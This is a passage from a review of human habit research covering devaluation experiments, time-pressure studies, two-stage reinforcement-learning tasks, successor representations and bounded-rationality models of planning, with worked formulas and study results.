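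But someone who has just eaten a bowl of M&Ms may keep pressing because they want more to take home. Smokers in another experiment went on working for cigarettes after smoking as much as they wanted, because they knew the craving would return. Others may press because they are bored or think a high score will please the experimenter. All of them are pursuing an outcome, though not the one the experimenter has in mind.

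*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) replaced the snacks with money to rule out such motives. At the University of Málaga, 107 students pressed keys for pictures of diamonds and gold bars, each of which added to their pay. After one or three days of training, a message announced that gold would now reduce their pay. Most students stopped pressing for gold, and again longer training did not make them less likely to stop. The researchers classed 24 of the 55 people with short training as relatively insensitive to the change, but only 12 of the 52 with long training. Even these people usually cut back somewhat, and a few were misclassified as insensitive because they had pressed very little to begin with, although they then stopped completely.

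People who still rated the gold as fairly pleasant after the announcement tended to adjust less. The researchers found the same tendency when they reanalyzed data from Pool and colleagues and from Gera and colleagues. This suggests that some apparent habits were attempts to get a reward people still wanted. But the correlations were only 0.32, 0.20 and 0.28, so most of the variation between people remains unexplained. The study also had no comparison group working for snacks, and a warning about money may simply get people's attention better than a full stomach does.

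The link with worry and anxiety did not reappear in Málaga. Another 2025 experiment, *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control*, put people under acute stress and found that it neither strengthened habits nor weakened goal-directed control. Long-term worry might work differently, but the evidence for its effect now looks weak.

### Strong habits or weak control

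Even if a person no longer wants the reward, persistence can have two causes. The habit may be strong, or the person may be bad at overriding it. Suppose a signal triggers the old response with probability *h*, and the person stops it in time with probability *g*. Then

*P*(slip) = *h* × (1 − *g*)

If extra practice doubles *h* from 0.4 to 0.8 in an attentive person whose *g* is 0.95, slips rise from 2 to 4 percent, which a small experiment would probably miss. In a distracted person whose *g* is 0.5, the same change raises them from 20 to 40 percent. Two people may slip equally often for different reasons. Someone with a strong habit and good control (*h* = 0.8, *g* = 0.75) slips 20 percent of the time, and so does someone with a weaker habit and worse control (*h* = 0.4, *g* = 0.5).

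Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder keep responding for worthless outcomes more than other people do. De Wit and colleagues think patients and healthy people may form similar habits but healthy people override them more easily, even though the patients' behaviour looks like a sign of overactive habits. In one study they describe, patients' slips were related to how well they knew which response led to which outcome, and not to how well they had learned which response went with which signal. In another, patients' slips went with unusual activity in the caudate, a region involved in goal-directed action, while the putamen looked normal.

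Differences among healthy people may have the same source. In the scanner study by Gera and colleagues, activity in regions associated with goal-directed control best predicted who would persist. The researchers could not relate changes in the putamen to individual participants' habits.

If goal-directed control usually hides habits, experimenters should be able to expose them by giving people less time to think or something else to think about.

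### Too little time to think

In *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019) had people practice a separate response to each of four signals. They then swapped the correct responses for two of the signals and let people learn the new arrangement. In the test, people had to respond at the same moment as the last of four evenly spaced tones. The researchers controlled how long people had to prepare by varying how long before that tone the signal appeared.

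When people had plenty of time, they gave the new response regardless of how much they had practiced the old one. When they had only about 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, they often gave the old one, and more often after four days of practice than after a single session. This suggests that the brain prepares the practiced response first and replaces it when a slower process produces the new one. Several later studies have found the same effect of preparation time. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025), people who had practiced more favored the familiar behavior when they responded within about a second, but this bias had largely disappeared by 2.5 to 3 seconds.

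The swapping task doesn't test outcome devaluation, because no outcome loses its value. Rafei and colleagues ran a swapping test and a devaluation test after the same training. Over six days, people made 1,440 responses to pictures of four colored buildings, choosing a phone or a bicycle each time. A correct choice earned points and a picture of either faces or a landscape. For 28 people, the researchers then swapped the correct response for two of the buildings. They told another 29 that one kind of picture was now worthless and that they should stop responding to the buildings that led to it. Everyone had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare each response.

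Time pressure had a large effect on the swapping task. With less than half a second to respond, people were right on 89 percent of the unchanged trials but only 64 percent of the swapped ones. With more than 1.1 seconds, they made the old response 28 percentage points less often. In the devaluation test, people held back on about 83 percent of the trials with worthless pictures even when they had almost no time.

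The researchers also gave each test a score that corrected for a general reluctance to respond when rushed. A score of 0 meant that someone always adjusted correctly, and higher scores meant worse adjustment. With more time, the average score fell from about 0.50 to 0.10 in the swapping task, but only from 0.38 to 0.32 in the devaluation test. One reason may be that people who don't know what to do can hold back, which counts as correct in the devaluation test.

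Poor memory may also have kept the devaluation score high. A person who can't remember what an action leads to won't adjust when its outcome becomes worthless, however long they have to think. People matched pictures to buildings correctly 93 percent of the time at the start, but only 79 percent after six days. The researchers retrained them before the test, but those who had known less still tended to make more slips.

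The study had no group with less practice, so it can't show how much of the interference came from the six days of training. Rafei and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Du and Haith that used much older habits, such as linking A with 1 and B with 2. People who had to hold back a response under time pressure showed effects of long practice only when the response relied on these links from outside the laboratory, perhaps because they had spent years learning the alphabet but only several days pressing keys.

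### Other things to think about

In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022), Watson, Gladwin and colleagues designed a game in which vans and scooters carry different kinds of ice cream. Players learn to press the space bar for vehicles whose ice cream earns points and to let the others pass. Some of the ice creams then gain or lose value. Players made more mistakes with these than with the unchanged ones, which suggests that the old responses interfered. More practice made responses feel more automatic but did not make them harder to change.

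Van Timmeren, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *Taxing working memory shifts the balance from goals to stimulus-response habits*, used the same task but gave half the participants something to keep in mind during the test. That half responded more often for outcomes that had lost their value. The extra load came after training, so it can't have strengthened the habits, but it probably made them harder to override. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* (2019) found no increase in habits when people were distracted while learning. Five times as much training in a single session made no difference either.

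Habits may also form more readily in people's normal surroundings. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023) had 133 people play a game on their own phones. Players could open it at any hour to land a spaceship and dig for gold, which was worth real money. Half opened it more than about 50 times a day. On the third day for some and the tenth for others, players got a message that the warehouse was full, so they could keep no more gold until the next day. Opening the game again that day would only cost them gold.

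The researchers' statistical model implies that after short training, people opened the game about 88 percent less than on the day before, and after long training, 72 to 77 percent less. This is some of the best evidence that repetition makes people less sensitive to outcomes, but it has weaknesses. The researchers had to replace their planned statistical model because it didn't suit the data. Their measure of each person's flexibility did not differ between short and long training, and people were no less likely to stop completely after long training.

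### Attentive adults and conspicuous tests

All these experiments may show that healthy adults act mainly for outcomes as long as they are paying attention. Alternatively, the training may be too short to create strong habits, and the tests may make the change too obvious to miss. De Wit and colleagues allow for both explanations. They cite a diary study in which a new everyday habit took 66 days to form on average, and up to 254 days in some people.

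The time-pressure results count against the idea that laboratory training is too weak to create any habit, because four days of practice interfered with a new response, though only for a fraction of a second. They support the idea that the usual tests are too easy, because people who adjust well when given time make many more mistakes when rushed. The usual tests make it much easier to remember that the outcome has changed, for example by announcing that gold now costs money or by visibly removing an electrode from a person's wrist.

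Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), who study habits more broadly, argue that places, times of day and preceding actions trigger habits directly, without any active goal. This is compatible with the laboratory failures if these cues start actions that people correct when they notice a problem. But the tests may not all measure the same thing. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) compared six of them and found no evidence that people who were more habitual on one were also more habitual on another. The results didn't match people's reports of their daily habits either. One of the six tests measured model-free learning, which is another reason not to equate model-free learning with habit. Repeating a choice did make people more likely to choose it again, even when it had never earned them a reward.

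The experiments show that most healthy adults can stop a well-practiced action almost at once when they know its result has become worthless and have about a second to respond. They are weaker evidence about people who know this but aren't thinking about it, like the driver who turned towards the closed bridge, because in most of the experiments people learned of the change just before the test and had little else to think about.

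## Two-stage tasks: repeating what was rewarded or planning from a model

A devaluation test usually makes one obvious change to the value of one outcome, whereas in a two-stage task the value of every outcome drifts from round to round. Researchers can therefore check hundreds of times whether people repeat whatever last earned a reward or work out which action is now most likely to earn one.

The difference is clearest when an unusual event leads to a reward. Suppose roadworks divert the number 4 bus down a street that normally only the number 9 serves, and a passenger on the 4 discovers an excellent bakery there. The next time she wants bread, she could take the 4 again because that is how she got bread before, or the 9 because it normally goes past the bakery.

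### The two calculations

As in the bridge example, a person using model-free control corrects the stored value of an action, *Q*(*a*), after each result:

*Q*(*a*) ← *Q*(*a*) + *α*(*r* − *Q*(*a*))

Here *r* is the reward, *α* again sets the size of the correction, and the arrow means that the new value replaces the old one. This version leaves out the value of the next situation. The passenger's bread raises the value of the 4 and doesn't change the value of the 9.

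Under model-based control, a person works out the value of an action from what it is likely to lead to:

*Q*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*s*′|*a*) × *V*(*s*′)

*P*(*s*′|*a*) is the probability that action *a* leads to situation *s*′, and *V*(*s*′) is the value of the best option there. The sum runs over every situation that might follow. When the passenger finds the bakery, *V* rises for that street, and so does the value of any bus that usually goes there.

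Researchers usually fit people's choices with a weighted mixture of the two values:

*Q*(*a*) = *w* × *Q*<sub>model-based</sub>(*a*) + (1 − *w*) × *Q*<sub>model-free</sub>(*a*)

A weight *w* of 1 means pure planning, and 0 means pure reliance on stored values. Because people don't always choose the option with the higher value, a further formula turns the difference between two options into a probability:

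*P*(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*β*(*Q*(*a*) − *Q*(*b*))</sup>)

The larger *β* is, the more reliably the person picks the better option. For each person, researchers look for the values of *w*, *α* and *β* that make that person's choices most probable.

### A reward after an unusual turn

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, had 17 people play 201 rounds of such a game in a brain scanner. In each round, a person first chose between two Tibetan characters, here called A and B. Choosing A led to a pink pair of options 70 percent of the time and to a blue pair 30 percent of the time, and B did the reverse. The person then chose one option from that pair and won either a coin worth 20 pence or nothing. The chance of winning the coin drifted slowly between 25 and 75 percent, separately for each of the four second-stage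 options. The researchers told people that each character led mainly to one pair, but not which one.

Suppose *α* and all the starting values are 0.5. Someone chooses A, lands unexpectedly on the blue pair, picks an option and wins a coin. The stored value of A rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.75, while B stays at 0.5, so model-free control favors choosing A again.

The planner raises the value of the winning blue option to 0.75 instead, and then works out what each character is worth:

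*Q*(A) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

*Q*(B) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

B is now better because it usually leads to the blue pair. The two kinds of control favor different choices only after an unusual turn.

| Last round | Model-free control | Model-based control |
|---|---|---|
| Usual pair, coin | Repeat | Repeat |
| Usual pair, nothing | Switch | Switch |
| Unusual pair, coin | Repeat | Switch |
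| Unusual pair, nothing | Switch | Repeat |

People's choices showed both patterns. A coin made them more likely to repeat their first choice, which pure planning doesn't predict. But the effect of the coin also depended on whether the turn had been usual, which stored values alone don't predict. Estimated individually, 14 of the 17 participants reliably showed the effect of reward, ten showed the sign of planning, and seven showed both. The median *w* was 0.39, and half the participants fell between 0.29 and 0.59. In the worked example, someone with the median weight would value A at 0.68 and B at 0.57, so would tend to choose A again.

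A weight of 0.39 could mean that people blended the two values in every round, or that they planned in some rounds and repeated rewarded choices in others. It doesn't mean that they planned in 39 percent of the rounds. Daw and colleagues assumed that each person's weight stayed constant.

The brain scans complicated the idea of two separate systems. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, follows prediction errors, and many researchers had taken it as the mark of model-free learning. But the activity reflected both model-free values and values from planning, and it reflected planning more strongly in people whose choices did too. A purely model-free signal would not have depended on the odds linking the characters to the pairs, even in people who used those odds to choose. Daw and colleagues suggest that planning may help train the stored values, so that a person can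 later make the choice that planning favored without working it out again. The scanner can't separate the sources of activity in a region, though, so part of the signal may have come from elsewhere in the brain.

### Planning with the wrong model

For almost a decade, other experiments with the task found similar mixtures. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare of the University of Zurich came to doubt this interpretation by accident. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task*, a short account of their research, describes how they designed a two-stage task to study habits and got results that neither kind of control could produce. A reward sometimes made people less likely to repeat a choice. Feher da Silva and Hare concluded that their participants had misunderstood the game.

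They therefore rewrote the instructions as a story, an idea taken from a children's version of the task. The player traveled by magic carpet in one version and by spaceship in another. The story gave a reason for the unusual turns instead of just stating that they sometimes happened, but the probabilities were the same as in the original task. *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) reported a median *w* of 0.76 for the carpet and 0.79 for the spaceship, with 45 people across the two versions. The median was 0.27 in an earlier replication with abstract instructions and 206 people. Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) wrote in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* that the more detailed instructions left "little, if any, simple model-free influence".

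They also simulated players who always planned but misunderstood the game. One kind believed that one first-stage symbol was unlucky and halved the value of everything that followed. Another kind learned much more from what happened after a usual turn (*α* = 0.8) than after an unusual one (*α* = 0.2), as someone might who thinks unusual turns are flukes. The standard analysis wrongly classified both kinds as mixtures of planning and model-free control.

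The worked example shows how uneven learning produces this error. A planner who learns equally from every round favors A by 0.10 after a coin and a usual turn, and B by 0.10 after a coin and an unusual one. These effects cancel, so on average a coin does not make this planner more likely to repeat the choice. A planner who learns unevenly favors A by 0.16 in the first case and B by 0.04 in the second. On average, a coin makes this planner more likely to repeat the choice, which researchers normally count as the sign of model-free control.

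The simulations show that people who misunderstand the task can appear to mix the two strategies, but not that this happened in the people Daw and colleagues tested. The spaceship game provided some direct evidence of such confusion. Different opening displays in the game could mean the same thing. A stored value is tied to the display on which the reward was earned, so a reward should influence choices less when a different display appears. But rewards had about the same influence either way, so people had apparently applied what they learned from one display to the other. The small remaining effect of reward therefore probably came from a wrong model of the task rather than from stored values.

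### Clearer instructions and the remaining pull of reward

Researchers at the Autonomous University of Madrid later told the magic-carpet story to 59 students and again found a mixture of repeating rewarded choices and planning. The mixture remained when they excluded everyone who had answered a question about the rules incorrectly. Another 59 students played with the symbols in fixed places, so that choosing a given symbol always meant pressing the same key. Reward influenced this group's choices somewhat more, although the estimated *w* was about the same. This fits the idea that stored values attach partly to movements. The study also makes it unlikely that a good story always eliminates the influence of past rewards.

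People rarely seem to work out the game's structure without an explanation. In an experiment in Lisbon and New York, 67 healthy volunteers played a simplified version without knowing how it worked. After 900 rounds, only ten showed clear signs of planning. The researchers then explained the game to 41 of the others, and 21 of them began to plan in the next session, compared with one of the 16 who got no explanation. So most people failed to plan at least partly because they didn't know the structure. But as in the original task, the players who repeated rewarded choices may have been relying either on stored values or on a mistaken theory of the game.

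A more recent experiment used a simpler game in which a wrong theory was easier to rule out. In *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*, Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues (2026) asked 504 people to choose between colored shapes on the left and right of a screen. Only the color affected the chance of a reward, and the sides were random. Half the participants heard a story in which the shapes were leaves, the wind decided where they landed, and a wizard paid for the colors he liked. Everyone had to answer every question about the rules correctly before starting.

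The researchers then looked at rounds in which two new colors replaced the previous pair, so the last reward was irrelevant to which side to choose. People who had heard the story chose the same side again 47 percent of the time after a reward and 44 percent of the time after no reward. The difference is small, but people more prone to the error of repeating a rewarded side chose the better color less often and earned less. Among 158 people who played on three consecutive days, practice did not reduce the error and may have increased it. The researchers found the same pattern when they reanalyzed data from 50 people who had played a two-stage task with story instructions.

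This is good evidence that rewards can influence people in ways they know to be irrelevant. Most of Feher da Silva and Hare's case still holds, because people who understood the game based their choices overwhelmingly on the color. The 39:61 split from 2011 therefore probably overstates how much people rely on stored values when they understand a task, but they still rely on them to some extent.

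### When people think planning is worth it

Planning takes effort, and in the original task it earns players little extra. Suppose the best pink option has a 60 percent chance of a coin and the best blue one a 50 percent chance. Choosing A then gives a 57 percent chance of a coin, and choosing B gives 53 percent. A player who works out that A is better gains only 0.04 coins on average, or less than a penny. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off* (2016) documented this weakness and introduced a version in which planners earn more. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* makes the same point about the original task. Someone who has a low *w* in that task may be perfectly able to plan but see no reason to.

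Theories of arbitration try to explain how people settle on one kind of control. Daw and two colleagues proposed in 2005 that people rely on whichever method is currently less uncertain. Stored values are unreliable at first because each takes many experiences to become accurate. A planner learns more from each experience, since one discovery about the blue pair changes the value of every action that leads there. With long practice in a stable world, stored values become as reliable as planning. When payoffs keep changing, as in the two-stage task, they never quite do, so people should keep planning.

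Other theories, known as cost-benefit theories, hold that people plan when they expect the extra reward to be worth the extra effort. The two kinds of theory predict different results when an experimenter multiplies all the prizes by five, because this makes planning more valuable without making stored values any less reliable. Kool and colleagues reported in 2017 that people do plan more when more is at stake, which supports the cost-benefit theories.

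In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can also learn, without being told, when planning is worthwhile. Each round of their game began with one of two pairs of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always flew to a red planet and the other to a purple one. If a trip to the red planet has just gone well, a planner will choose the red-bound ship even if the next round offers the other pair. Someone using stored values has learned only about the ship they took.

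For the first 125 rounds, one group of students usually saw the same pair as in the previous round, and another group usually saw the pair change. Transferring what they had learned from one pair to the other was more useful to the second group. Both groups then played another 125 rounds in which the pair changed half the time. The mean *w* in these later rounds was 0.67 for the first group and 0.79 for the second, so people seem to have carried over what they had learned about the value of planning.

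The effect was modest, with a good deal of overlap between the two groups' weights, and it appeared only in the fitted mixture. When Held and colleagues directly compared how often the 140 students returned to a planet after a good or bad result, they found no reliable difference between the groups. The experiment also doesn't clearly favor one theory of arbitration. Frequent changes of pair make planning more profitable, but they also mean that a ship's stored value is more often out of date, so people could have learned to distrust stored values instead.

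In response to Feher da Silva and Hare, Held and colleagues argue that their result would be informative even if no one used stored values. They say the first group might have relied on a simple but wrong model because it took less effort, and would still have been weighing effort against reward. This is reasonable, but it means the experiment is better evidence of how much effort people make than of which calculation they use.

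### Flexible choices without looking ahead

Signs of planning can be misleading too. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) examined the choices that different strategies produce in the two-stage task. A player might learn the rule "after a coin from the blue pair, choose B; after a coin from the pink pair, choose A". Choices that follow this rule look like planning in the rounds meant to identify it, but the player doesn't have to predict anything. As with the doctor's rule for antibiotics, somebody may have worked out the consequences earlier, or the player may have noticed that the rule works.

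Some evidence suggests that people do look ahead. In a 2015 experiment that Held and colleagues cite, 20 people played a two-stage task in which pictures of faces, tools, body parts and scenes marked the stages. Each kind of picture produces a recognizable pattern of brain activity. When people's choices fit model-based control, brain scans showed traces of the pictures before they appeared. A player who used only a rule about the last coin would not need to anticipate the pictures.

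Another possibility lies between stored values and full planning. In the successor representation, a person stores how often one situation tends to lead to others, and stores the worth of each situation separately. The value of a situation *s* is then

*V*(*s*) = Σ *M*(*s*, *s*′) × *R*(*s*′)

*R*(*s*′) is the reward in situation *s*′. *M*(*s*, *s*′) is the number of future visits to *s*′ that the person expects after being in *s*, with later visits counting for less. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* gives the definition as

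*M*(*s*, *s*′) = expected value of Σ *γ*<sup>*t*</sup> × [1 if the person is in *s*′ after *t* steps, otherwise 0]

where *γ* is a number between 0 and 1. If *γ* is 0.9, a visit two steps away counts as 0.81. A person can learn *M* from experience through prediction errors, much as they would learn stored values, and never has to trace a route step by step when choosing.

This method handles news about rewards well but news about routes badly. If the driver from the bridge example hears that her office has closed for the day, she can lower *R* for the office, which immediately lowers the value of every route there. If she hears that the bridge has closed, *M* still implies that the usual turn leads to the office. To revise *M*, she would normally have to take the turn and find the barrier.

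Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) used this difference to test people, in a procedure that *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes. People first learn two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. They then see only the later parts of the sequences, with one change. In one condition, the rewards have swapped. In the other, the final pictures have swapped places but kept their rewards, so the second picture of each sequence now leads to the other sequence's original final picture. Finally, people choose between the two opening pictures, which they haven't seen since the change.

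The better starting point has become the worse one in both conditions, so a perfect planner should switch each time. Stored values for the opening pictures haven't changed, so someone who relies on them should switch in neither condition. Someone who uses the successor representation should switch when the rewards have moved but not when the paths have. People switched in both conditions, but more often when the rewards had moved. They seem to have used something like the successor representation along with some planning.

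A planner who learned about paths more slowly than about rewards would show the same difference. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026) compares people's choices with those of alternative models, including a simulated planner of this kind with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for paths. The result is therefore evidence that people find changed paths harder than changed rewards, but weaker evidence about how they store what they know.

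### Habits without values

Model-free control became the standard mathematical description of habit because it is quick and slow to adjust, even though a habit in the older sense involves no estimate of reward. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, argue that the two are different things. In their account, people strengthen a habit simply by performing the action, whatever comes of it. In its simplest form, each time a person performs action *a* in a given situation, the strength of the habit changes by

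*H*(*a*) ← *H*(*a*) + *α*(1 − *H*(*a*))

For the actions the person didn't choose, a 0 replaces the 1, so those habits weaken. The formula doesn't include the reward *r*, so if *α* is 0.1, ten repetitions raise the strength from 0 to 0.65 however many of them were rewarded. Useful habits form because people usually begin by choosing an action for its results, and repetition then makes it a habit.

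Miller, Ludvig and colleagues trace the idea that habits form through repetition rather than reward back to early psychologists such as William James. They tested it with a computer simulation, not on living creatures (The Brown Daily Herald, *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward*, 2019). The simulation can show that repetition alone is enough to produce habit-like behavior, but not that human habits form this way.

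*A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) reanalyzed seven datasets from 594 people. In most of them, people learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each of several pictures. When there were only two or three pictures, they avoided keys that had already proved wrong. With six pictures, they mostly did not, and in two of the datasets, late errors were more often repeats of earlier ones. Model-free learning predicts the opposite, because each failure should lower the value of the wrong key.

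The best explanation combined two processes. One was working memory, which learns from a single result but holds only a few items and soon loses them. The other was a link between picture and key that strengthened slowly with repetition, as much after "incorrect" as after "correct". On its own, the slow process would do no better than chance. But with working memory, people choose correctly often enough for repetition to strengthen the right links, and the result looks much like learning from reward. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, also question whether a few gradually updated values can explain how people learn from reward.

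Repetition alone can't easily explain the results of the experiment with colored leaves. Participants chose the same side again more often after a reward than after a failure, and Ben-Artzi and colleagues separated this effect from any general tendency to repeat or switch. Working memory doesn't obviously explain the effect either, because it was stronger in people with less working memory. So people may form value-free habits and also have a slow learning process that responds to reward.

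The two-stage task is a poor measure of habit, and Nebe and colleagues object to using it as one because model-free learning depends on rewards. Gera and colleagues had participants play a two-stage task after the phone game about digging for gold. People's model-free scores were related to how much they had adjusted when the gold lost its value. The researchers had expected model-free learning to be more closely linked to habits after short training than after long training, but the length of training did not affect the link. Daw and colleagues saw no sign that people became more habitual over their 201 rounds. They did find that people tended to repeat their previous first-stage choice whether or not it had been rewarded, which is the kind of repetition Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig have in mind.

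### A short game and ordinary life

A game of a few hundred rounds can show that adults who understand a small chain of causes will use that understanding, even with only two seconds to choose. They often resist repeating a choice that was just rewarded, because they realize the reward came by luck. This ability must help people outside the laboratory, where lucky accidents are common.

The game is less informative about how often people use the ability. A laboratory player has nothing else to do, learns the result within seconds and has one obvious aim, winning coins. The bus passenger may be thinking about work when she boards, and nobody has explained the bus network to her. If she wrongly believes that the 4 has permanently changed its route, she will take it again after careful thought and seem to be acting out of habit. Such mistakes could be common, since most of the Lisbon and New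 York volunteers failed to discover a simple structure in 900 attempts. But people have years to learn the layout of their own town and can ask a neighbor.

A person's *w* also doesn't measure the share of daily life that the person plans, because it changes with the instructions, the rewards and the recent sequence of spaceships. Held and colleagues suggest that grocery stores could encourage healthier choices by moving products around, so that shoppers have to think about what they want. But shoppers who can't find their usual cereal may just search the shelves for it, without reconsidering what to buy.

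## How far ahead people plan and what they leave out

A cook who knows ten dishes and is planning five dinners can choose from 100,000 different menus. At one menu a second, comparing them all would take nearly 28 hours. With *b* options at each of *d* steps there are *b*<sup>*d*</sup> sequences, so every extra step multiplies the work by *b*. The two-stage task avoids this problem because it has only two steps with two options each. In most of life, people can't compare every possible sequence, so they have to leave something out when they plan.

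### Taking the first option that is good enough

The social scientist Herbert Simon argued in 1955 and 1956 that a sensible way of deciding has to suit both the environment and the limits of the mind. This was the origin of bounded rationality. Simon suggested that people often satisfice, which means they take the first option that meets their standard of what is good enough, called an aspiration level. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give the example of someone who can choose one of seven gambles and wants to win at least $5. The second gamble pays between $5.50 and $9.75, so the person takes it without looking at the other five.

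One of those five might have been better, but looking takes time. Suppose each option is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $10, and the person can always go back to an earlier one. Someone whose best option so far is worth *a* dollars has a (10 − *a*)/10 chance of finding a better one at the next look, and the improvement would average (10 − *a*)/2. The next look is therefore worth

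(10 − *a*)² / 20

The next look is worth $1.25 if *a* is 5 and 45 cents if *a* is 7. A person who values the time and effort of each look at 45 cents should therefore hold out for $7, and one who values them at $1.25 should settle for $5. Lieder and Griffiths cite a 2011 proof by Caplin and colleagues that satisficing with an adjustable aspiration level is the best strategy in certain problems where information is costly.

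### Two views of simple rules

Gigerenzer and his colleagues built on Simon's idea, arguing that people use simple heuristics that exploit regularities in their surroundings, and that these heuristics can predict better than a fuller calculation when the world is uncertain.

For example, a commuter wants to predict the travel time on three routes that average 27, 30 and 33 minutes. Single trips vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 6 minutes. The rule "every route takes 30 minutes" misses the true averages by 3, 0 and 3 minutes, so its mean squared error is 6. If the commuter instead tries each route twice and averages each route's times separately, the expected squared error is 36/2, or 18. Separate averages become more accurate than the rule only after more than six trips on each route.

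The simple rule is more accurate than the commuter's calculation because the commuter has too little data, and a faster brain would not change that. A more careful calculation would be more accurate than both. If the commuter starts from 30 minutes and moves each estimate a quarter of the way towards the average of the two trips, the expected squared error falls to 4.5. The example therefore supports simple rules only over calculations that rely too heavily on small samples. The rule also cannot help the commuter choose among the three routes.

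Lieder and Griffiths developed Simon's idea in another direction, which they call resource-rational analysis. They propose that a good heuristic is the best use of limited computation. Of all the rules a given brain can carry out, it is the one with the highest value of

expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and mental effort

Lieder and Griffiths think evolution, childhood development and learning have already solved most of this problem, so people can use the rule without having to solve the problem each time they make a decision.

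Both schools expect people to use simple rules, often with good results, but they disagree about whether it helps to ask which rule is best. Gigerenzer's school rejects optimality as a standard and looks for simple rules that work well in particular environments. Lieder and Griffiths start from the problem and the mind's limits, and derive the rule people should use. They allow for ignorance by judging a rule against what people have been able to learn about the world.

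### Choosing the costs afterwards

Critics say that resource-rational analysis can explain any behavior if researchers can choose the costs. In the satisficing formula, every stopping point between $0 and $10 is optimal for some cost per look. Settling for $5 is optimal if a look costs $1.25, and settling for $7 is optimal if it costs 45 cents. If researchers infer the cost from where a person stopped, calling that person rational doesn't rule out any stopping point. The same problem arose when the two desserts counted as different outcomes.

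Lieder and Griffiths concede that their method adds "two additional degrees of freedom", the mental resources a person has and the time or effort it takes to use them. They say researchers should base these assumptions on evidence or test them separately. Critics respond that few studies fix all the relevant numbers in advance.

Researchers can test whether search costs explain a person's choices by holding the cost constant and changing the problem. Suppose someone settles for $5 because each look at another option costs $1.25, and researchers then raise the maximum value of the options from $10 to $20. If the person already has an option worth *a*, the next look is worth (20 − *a*)²/40 on average, so they should hold out for about $12.93. If they still accept $5, or only double their standard to $10, the explanation is wrong.

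Fleig-Goldstein (2026) defends the method by arguing that models are easier to refute when they assume people are more rational. Researchers can therefore start with a very rational model and add limits only when the evidence requires them. This is a good reason to start with such a model, but a weaker defense of one that researchers have already revised several times, because each new limit lets it fit more behavior. Lieder and Griffiths themselves say it is too early to know how closely people approach the ideal.

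### Paying to look at consequences

An online game lets researchers observe how people decide what to think about. The player moves a cartoon spider three steps through a web, and each junction holds a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. The game hides these values, but the player can click on a junction to reveal its value and then has to wait three seconds. Each click stands for considering one possible consequence, and the wait means that considering more of them takes longer. The player can stop clicking and start moving at any time.

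The researchers calculated which clicks would earn the most after subtracting their cost. The best strategy in this web is usually to look further along whichever route seems best so far, and to stop when it is well ahead of the next best. In the first experiment, 95 people put 82 percent of their clicks on the best route so far, compared with 52 percent for random clicking. They earned 0.9 points less per round than they could have with the same number of clicks, but 4.9 points more than with random clicking.

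People also changed their strategy to suit the web. In the second experiment, with 298 people, the large gains and losses were at the start of each route, at the end, or anywhere along it. Players tended to compare first steps when those mattered most, and to follow one route to its end when the last step mattered most. In a third experiment, 291 people could click anywhere. When the largest values were at the end, they usually looked there first and worked backwards.

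The optimal strategy predicted people's clicks better than flexible combinations of simple rules in seven of eight settings. The researchers estimated the cost of a click separately for each person, but that one number had to account for where the person clicked, in what order, and when they stopped. These results are a fairly strong answer to the charge that the theory can fit anything.

The model also made some wrong predictions. People paid less attention than they should have to how much better the best route was than the next best. They also preferred to look at the steps in the order of travel, even when the order made no difference. The researchers added this preference to the model afterwards, which is the kind of repair that critics complain about. But the change also improved predictions in a new task, in which 93 people planned road trips and looked up hotel prices by typing the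 names of cities.

The game may make people look like better planners than they are. The screen kept every revealed value in view, and players got practice with immediate feedback, which people rarely have when they choose a career.

### Stopping at a large loss

Players who have to plan in their heads take cruder shortcuts. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012), 46 people in London first memorized how six boxes were connected. At each box, they could press one of two keys, each leading to a different box, and each move gained or lost a fixed amount of money. In each round, they started from a random box and tried to earn as much as possible over two to eight moves. The number of possible sequences rose from four with two moves to 256 with eight.

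Some moves brought a large loss but opened the way to a gain of 140 pence. The loss was 70 pence for one group, 100 for another and 140 for the third. Huys and colleagues suspected that people "prune" such branches, meaning that they stop thinking about a sequence as soon as they imagine a large loss in it. They described the value of a move as

*Q*(move) = immediate gain or loss + (1 − *p*) × value of the best continuation

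This is model-based control with an added chance, *p*, that planning stops after each move. The researchers let *p* take one value after large losses and another after all other moves. Suppose *p* is 0.6 after a large loss and 0 otherwise. Losing 70 and then gaining 140 earns 70, but a person who plans this way values it at −70 + 0.4 × 140, or −14, and would prefer a sequence that earns nothing.

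A model in which people always looked ahead to the end matched 77 percent of their choices. A model that included pruning and an attraction to boxes that had often led to rewards matched 91 percent. One box, for example, cost 20 pence to enter but was usually worth it because a large gain came next. People still entered it about 40 percent of the time on the last move of a round, when they could no longer collect that gain and could have gained 20 pence by going elsewhere.

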